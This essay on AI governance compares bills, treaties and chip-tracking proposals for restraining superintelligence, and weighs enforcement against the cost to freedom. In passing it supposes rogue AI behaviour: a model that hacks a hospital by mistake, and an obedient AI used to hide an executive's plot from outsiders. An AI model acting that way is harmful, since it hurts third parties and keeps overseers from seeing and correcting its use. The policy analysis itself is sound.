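The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that the public never uses. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the three proposals, this seems the most useful against a selfish executive, since outsiders would be present while he still needed to hide his plans.

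Another part of the SAFE AI Act, aimed at rogue AI, would make developers liable for *unintended* actions by their models that harmed other people. A hospital could seek compensation if a model hacked it by mistake, but would have to rely on other laws if the developer's chief executive had told the model to do it, because the action would then be intended.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it. If it passed in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

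All three bills would leave the main decisions to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. A president could refuse to approve the models of companies that opposed him, or ignore dangerous work by a company that supported him. Preserving state laws offers a partial check, though a state could not easily inspect a secret federal project. California, for example, already has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement it faster.

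Advocates of regulation want Congress to go further than the FRONTIER Act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, asking for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory audits by independent experts. They considered these the minimum and also wanted protection for whistleblowers. Employees who can safely report a plot would be especially valuable against misuse, because an obedient AI might give outsiders no sign of it.

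AI companies have also tried to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim is a critic of the bill, but companies that may come to control superintelligence have an obvious interest in how tightly the law constrains them.

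Congress has moved slowly even on less controversial measures. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The main proposals compared

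| Proposal | What it would forbid | Trigger | Enforcer | Penalty or sanction | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | AI outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | None | None | Public appeal | Not addressed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | Capabilities for the ban, 10^25 training operations for the pause | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of companies | Text published, formal introduction uncertain | Unclear |
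| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Power to neutralize the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Home Secretary and courts | In the draft, up to life in prison, or a fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover | Introduced, very unlikely to become law | Yes in the draft |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, some AI research | Training compute and number of chips | Coalition led by the United States and China | Possible sanctions against states that stay out | Proposal by researchers | Yes |
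| Aguirre's chip controls | Runaway development towards superintelligence | Use of chips beyond what they have permission to do | Governments, by international agreement | Chips stop working | Policy proposal | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deploying the most powerful AI without federal review | Deployment | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee | Unclear |
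| FRONTIER Act | Models that the regulator blocks | Evaluation, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Commerce Department | Blocking of the model | House bill, since revised | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Release | Commerce Department | Refusal of approval | Senate bill | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that the regulator blocks, growth in capabilities beyond any limit it sets | Evaluation inside companies | Commerce Department | Blocking of the model, liability for unintended harm | Discussion draft | Unclear |

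## Could a ban be enforced, and at what cost to freedom?

A ban on superintelligence would work only if somebody could discover a forbidden project and stop it in time. This looks feasible while a leading AI needs many thousands of expensive chips in a few large data centers. It becomes harder as researchers learn to get the same results from fewer chips, and harder still if a powerful government refuses to cooperate. An enforcer who could overcome these difficulties might also have the kind of power that supporters of a ban want nobody to have.

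### Choosing what to measure

Inspectors could test whether a finished model was superintelligent, but by then its owner would already have it. A ban therefore needs a sign of danger that inspectors can measure in advance, and most plans use the amount of computation used in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this measure as a substitute for a better rule, under which an international body might approve a system only after seeing a convincing case that it was safe. Researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say much about how that rule would work.

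Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI needs, either, so Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training computation in their draft treaty. But companies have also learned to improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies, which makes the size of the training run a poorer guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody has already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. OpenAI's Astra may already be such an AI, so a treaty signed now might need these more intrusive controls from the start.

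Some earlier limits were much easier to define. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath gave the House of Lords an example in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, so the rule was ready before anyone needed it. Checking that limit only requires counting days, whereas experts would argue about whether a new model was superintelligent.

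### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: finding the computers, checking that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are genuine.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI sites, which belongs to the chip developer Huawei. They estimated its power from the type, size and number of its cooling units, and took water vapour and moving fans as signs that it was running. From this and data on chip sales, they calculated that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000, so inspectors would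 have to go inside to get an accurate count.

Chips in smaller buildings are easier to miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That total is also uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it between 558,000 and 2.8 million. The smuggling is a bad sign for a treaty but an imperfect guide, because China's government had not promised to enforce American export rules, whereas under a treaty it would have agreed to help find the chips.

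Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. They think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. At first, inspectors would also need constant physical access to the chips, since the technology for checking them remotely is at an early stage and an owner could refuse to install it. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

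Inspectors could safely miss some chips, but not many thousands in one place. If they missed 10,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, those chips could together reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day. A training run a thousand times larger would take the same chips about three years, which would give inspectors much longer to find them.

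### Progress that needs fewer chips

Better algorithms would gradually make chip controls less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, their treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

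One discovery can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven. A different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calculates how long a secret project would take to catch up if the leading developers stopped. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leading developers' compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on AI and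 had fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

To enforce the draft treaty's limits on research, governments would have to watch researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them. Governments would also rely on whistleblowers. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

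These checks depend heavily on the government that carries them out. Carlsmith expects a government that seriously wanted to stop AI research within its own borders to deter most of it, as governments already do with some weapons research. He is much less confident that the United States or China could rule out a secret, state-backed team in the other country. A team working on algorithms needs offices and some computers, neither of which would look unusual in satellite images. If each country expects the other to have such a team, each has a reason to set one up.

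### Countries that refuse

A country could refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and later expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose first cutting off its supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then imposing sanctions, and finally taking unspecified action to disrupt its AI project. This might work against a small country with no advanced chip factories of its own, but it could start a war if the country had nuclear weapons. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build their approved data centres in places where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. This would make cheating less attractive, but countries would also have to trust each other not to strike without cause.

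Other countries would have to respond quickly if one left the treaty, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to react, but they decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

In the Lords debate, the Conservative Lord Markham pointed out that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though a nuclear programme needs huge, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it first if the West held back. Al-Qaeda or a criminal gang could hardly hide the data centres this would take today, but a decade of better algorithms could make his fear much more realistic.

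### If China carried on

The most common objection to a ban is that China would overtake any country that stopped. The United States currently has far more computing power than China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

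Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones despite this shortage, so they would soon catch up with American models that had stopped improving. Building a superintelligence might take China longer. Suppose that required all of Colossus 2 with today's algorithms. A site with a fourteenth of the capacity could do the same work once algorithms were 14 times more efficient, which would take about 2.4 years if efficiency tripled annually. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, but the calculation suggests that China would not get there immediately if America stopped. Stopping would still be a serious risk if China never did the same.

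The American advantage also depends on export policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. But if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A government that feared being overtaken could reduce the danger by not selling the chips.

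These objections don't apply to a ban that both countries obey, and Carlsmith thinks they might have good reason to obey one. Suppose a government expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government has a reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50, and winning may not be worth that. Each side would then keep the agreement as long as it expected the other to.

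This reasoning works less well for misuse. In Carlsmith's argument, rivals hold back because building superintelligence would endanger the builder too. A ruler who was sure his system would obey him might put the risk of extinction at 2 percent if he built it and 1 percent if both sides waited. He could then gain control of the world by accepting one extra percentage point of risk, whatever his rival did. If governments thought they could control superintelligence, a treaty against it would therefore need stronger enforcement.

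The British government has not backed an international moratorium. When Lord Hunt asked about one in January, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators would oversee most AI where people use it, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. She also argued that Britain's resilience depended on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world". Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term because of President Trump's opposition to regulation, while Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Clement-Jones objected that nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator. The government's approach would also miss some misuse, because a health regulator can check the AI in a hospital but would never see a superintelligence that a company's chief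 executive was secretly using to gain power.

### What arms control has achieved

Nuclear arms control has limited nuclear weapons to nine states. No terrorist group is known to have had one, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Arms control has been much less successful at getting states that have the weapons to give them up. There were 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and Bostrom points out that decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament, even though eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. The nuclear record therefore supports limiting superintelligence to a few holders more than it supports banning it for everyone.

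The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons for everyone. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 but then secretly ran a huge weapons programme at many sites for years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty gave other countries no right to routine inspections. Carlsmith compares this failure with the problem of verifying a ban on AI research.

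Inspectors could track chips much as they track nuclear material, but work on algorithms is harder to check. It is more like biological research, where a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A treaty that limited only chips could borrow a good deal from nuclear inspections, but it would leave work on algorithms uninspected, and a lack of inspections let the Soviet biological weapons programme survive an earlier ban.

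Lord Hunt also mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 percent of countries have ratified, and Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both treaties show that rivals can agree to give up a technology. But few generals thought poison gas would win them a war, and companies could find substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Superintelligence could be harder to give up because it might be the most valuable weapon anyone has ever had.

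### Bostrom's four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

If technology does make it easy to destroy civilization, Bostrom sees four possible ways to prevent disaster.

The first is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would be almost impossible, and he thinks success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that a vaccine, for example, arrives before the disease it prevents. This could delay the danger, but it would not help if a weapon permanently had the advantage over every defence.

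The second way is to change what people want. Even if governments halved the number of people who would destroy civilization if they could, Bostrom estimates that the risk from an easily used weapon would fall by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many people it would take to destroy civilization with such a weapon. It might take one, a hundred, or ten thousand, and each could be about as likely. Reducing the number of dangerous people from 1,000 to 500 would make a difference only if the number needed was between 500 and 1,000. Changing motives would do more good if only a few governments had the weapon.

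The third way is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Governments could not wait for an emergency to build it, because building it would take years and a newly discovered weapon might leave only days. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a future government could switch it on for its own purposes.

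The fourth is global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. Even policing would require it, because if one country refused to watch its citizens, someone there could release a disease that killed people everywhere.

In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but says almost nothing about new dangers. Bostrom's reason was that the dangers are already well known. Hanson answers that anyone who speculates about the future should look for unfamiliar harms as well as unfamiliar benefits. He also fears that extreme examples, such as nuclear weapons that are easy to make, lead to bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that would justify more government against one that would justify less.

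Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and has never seen data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg also found no strong trend, and noted that the heaviest weapons need large support teams. This is a good reason not to give everyone a freedom tag today, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might do the support team's work.

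### Would the enforcer become the tyrant?

Bostrom accepts that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also notes that a single superpower could stabilize the world if it was dominant enough to impose its rules on everyone else. That would be a strange solution for someone who fears misuse, because the superpower could also impose whatever else it liked.

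The best reply is that a ban on building superintelligence would not require the Panopticon Bostrom describes, which is for a world where ordinary people already have the means of mass destruction. An early ban is meant to prevent that world from arriving. Inspectors would watch large data centres, and they would mostly record data about chips, not people's conversations. If they also had to question 50,000 researchers, that would be about one person in 160,000 worldwide.

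An inspectorate would not need a superintelligence of its own, either. Carlsmith cites the American aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft without building them. An official who can shut down a data centre has considerable power over the company that owns it, but cannot use that power to replace an army.

Carlsmith worries more about enforcement between countries, where there is no neutral regulator that both the United States and China would trust. He is especially concerned about plans in which one country or alliance, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military supremacy and then makes everyone else stop. Such an enforcer would be close to the single holder of superintelligence feared in the misuse argument. A treaty that several powers enforced together would be safer, though any one of them might block action against an ally.

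Scher and colleagues want to guard against abuse of their treaty by having several countries share control, with narrow powers and open procedures. They think the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. If AI development is heading that way, inspecting data centres seems a small loss of freedom by comparison.

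But enforcement would restrict freedom more as algorithms improved. Officials who at first inspected a few hundred large buildings would eventually have to look for small clusters, then single chips, and finally programs on home computers. At that stage, enforcing the ban would largely mean policing individuals. The reply is therefore much stronger for a five-year ban than for a fifty-year one.

### Pausing for a few years

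Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, and any company can drop out of the race. Neither step needs anyone else's agreement or concentrates power much, but the lead may be short and the other companies can carry on. National regulation could slow every company in a country. Countries could restrain development through a voluntary treaty, threats, or both. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international restraint.

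Carlsmith also thinks a good system needs a way to approve new AI once it is safe enough, but this could leak secrets to rivals. To judge an American AI, an international body would have to learn how it worked, and any staff who secretly reported to China could pass on what they learned and help a hidden Chinese project catch up. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian governments during a pause, a risk he thinks some AI safety advocates dismiss too easily.

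If restraint worked perfectly, Carlsmith would expect at least a few years of it to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Another year's delay would then be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks would be easy at first. He views delay more favourably than Bostrom does, partly because he gives weight to future generations and thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent is too high.

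In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Carlsmith mentions that a pause could provoke a political backlash that leaves people no safer, and that unused advances could build up and reach society all at once when the pause ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues there is also a considerable chance that society would drift from a pause into a lasting ban without ever choosing one. People who want superintelligence for its medical benefits would see that as a disaster, while those who think no one should ever hold it might be relieved.

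Carlsmith thinks governments and companies should try hard to become able to slow or stop AI, but should keep weighing the downsides as they learn more. He thinks a large group of countries could use chip controls to be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts they could be that confident for decades, and he opposes giving up alignment research to campaign only for a ban. He also thinks that renouncing superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and would be impossible anyway because enforcement would be too imperfect. A few years could help a great deal in learning how to control AI, but would do less to prevent misuse unless governments also used the time to settle who could give a superintelligence orders and who could overrule them.
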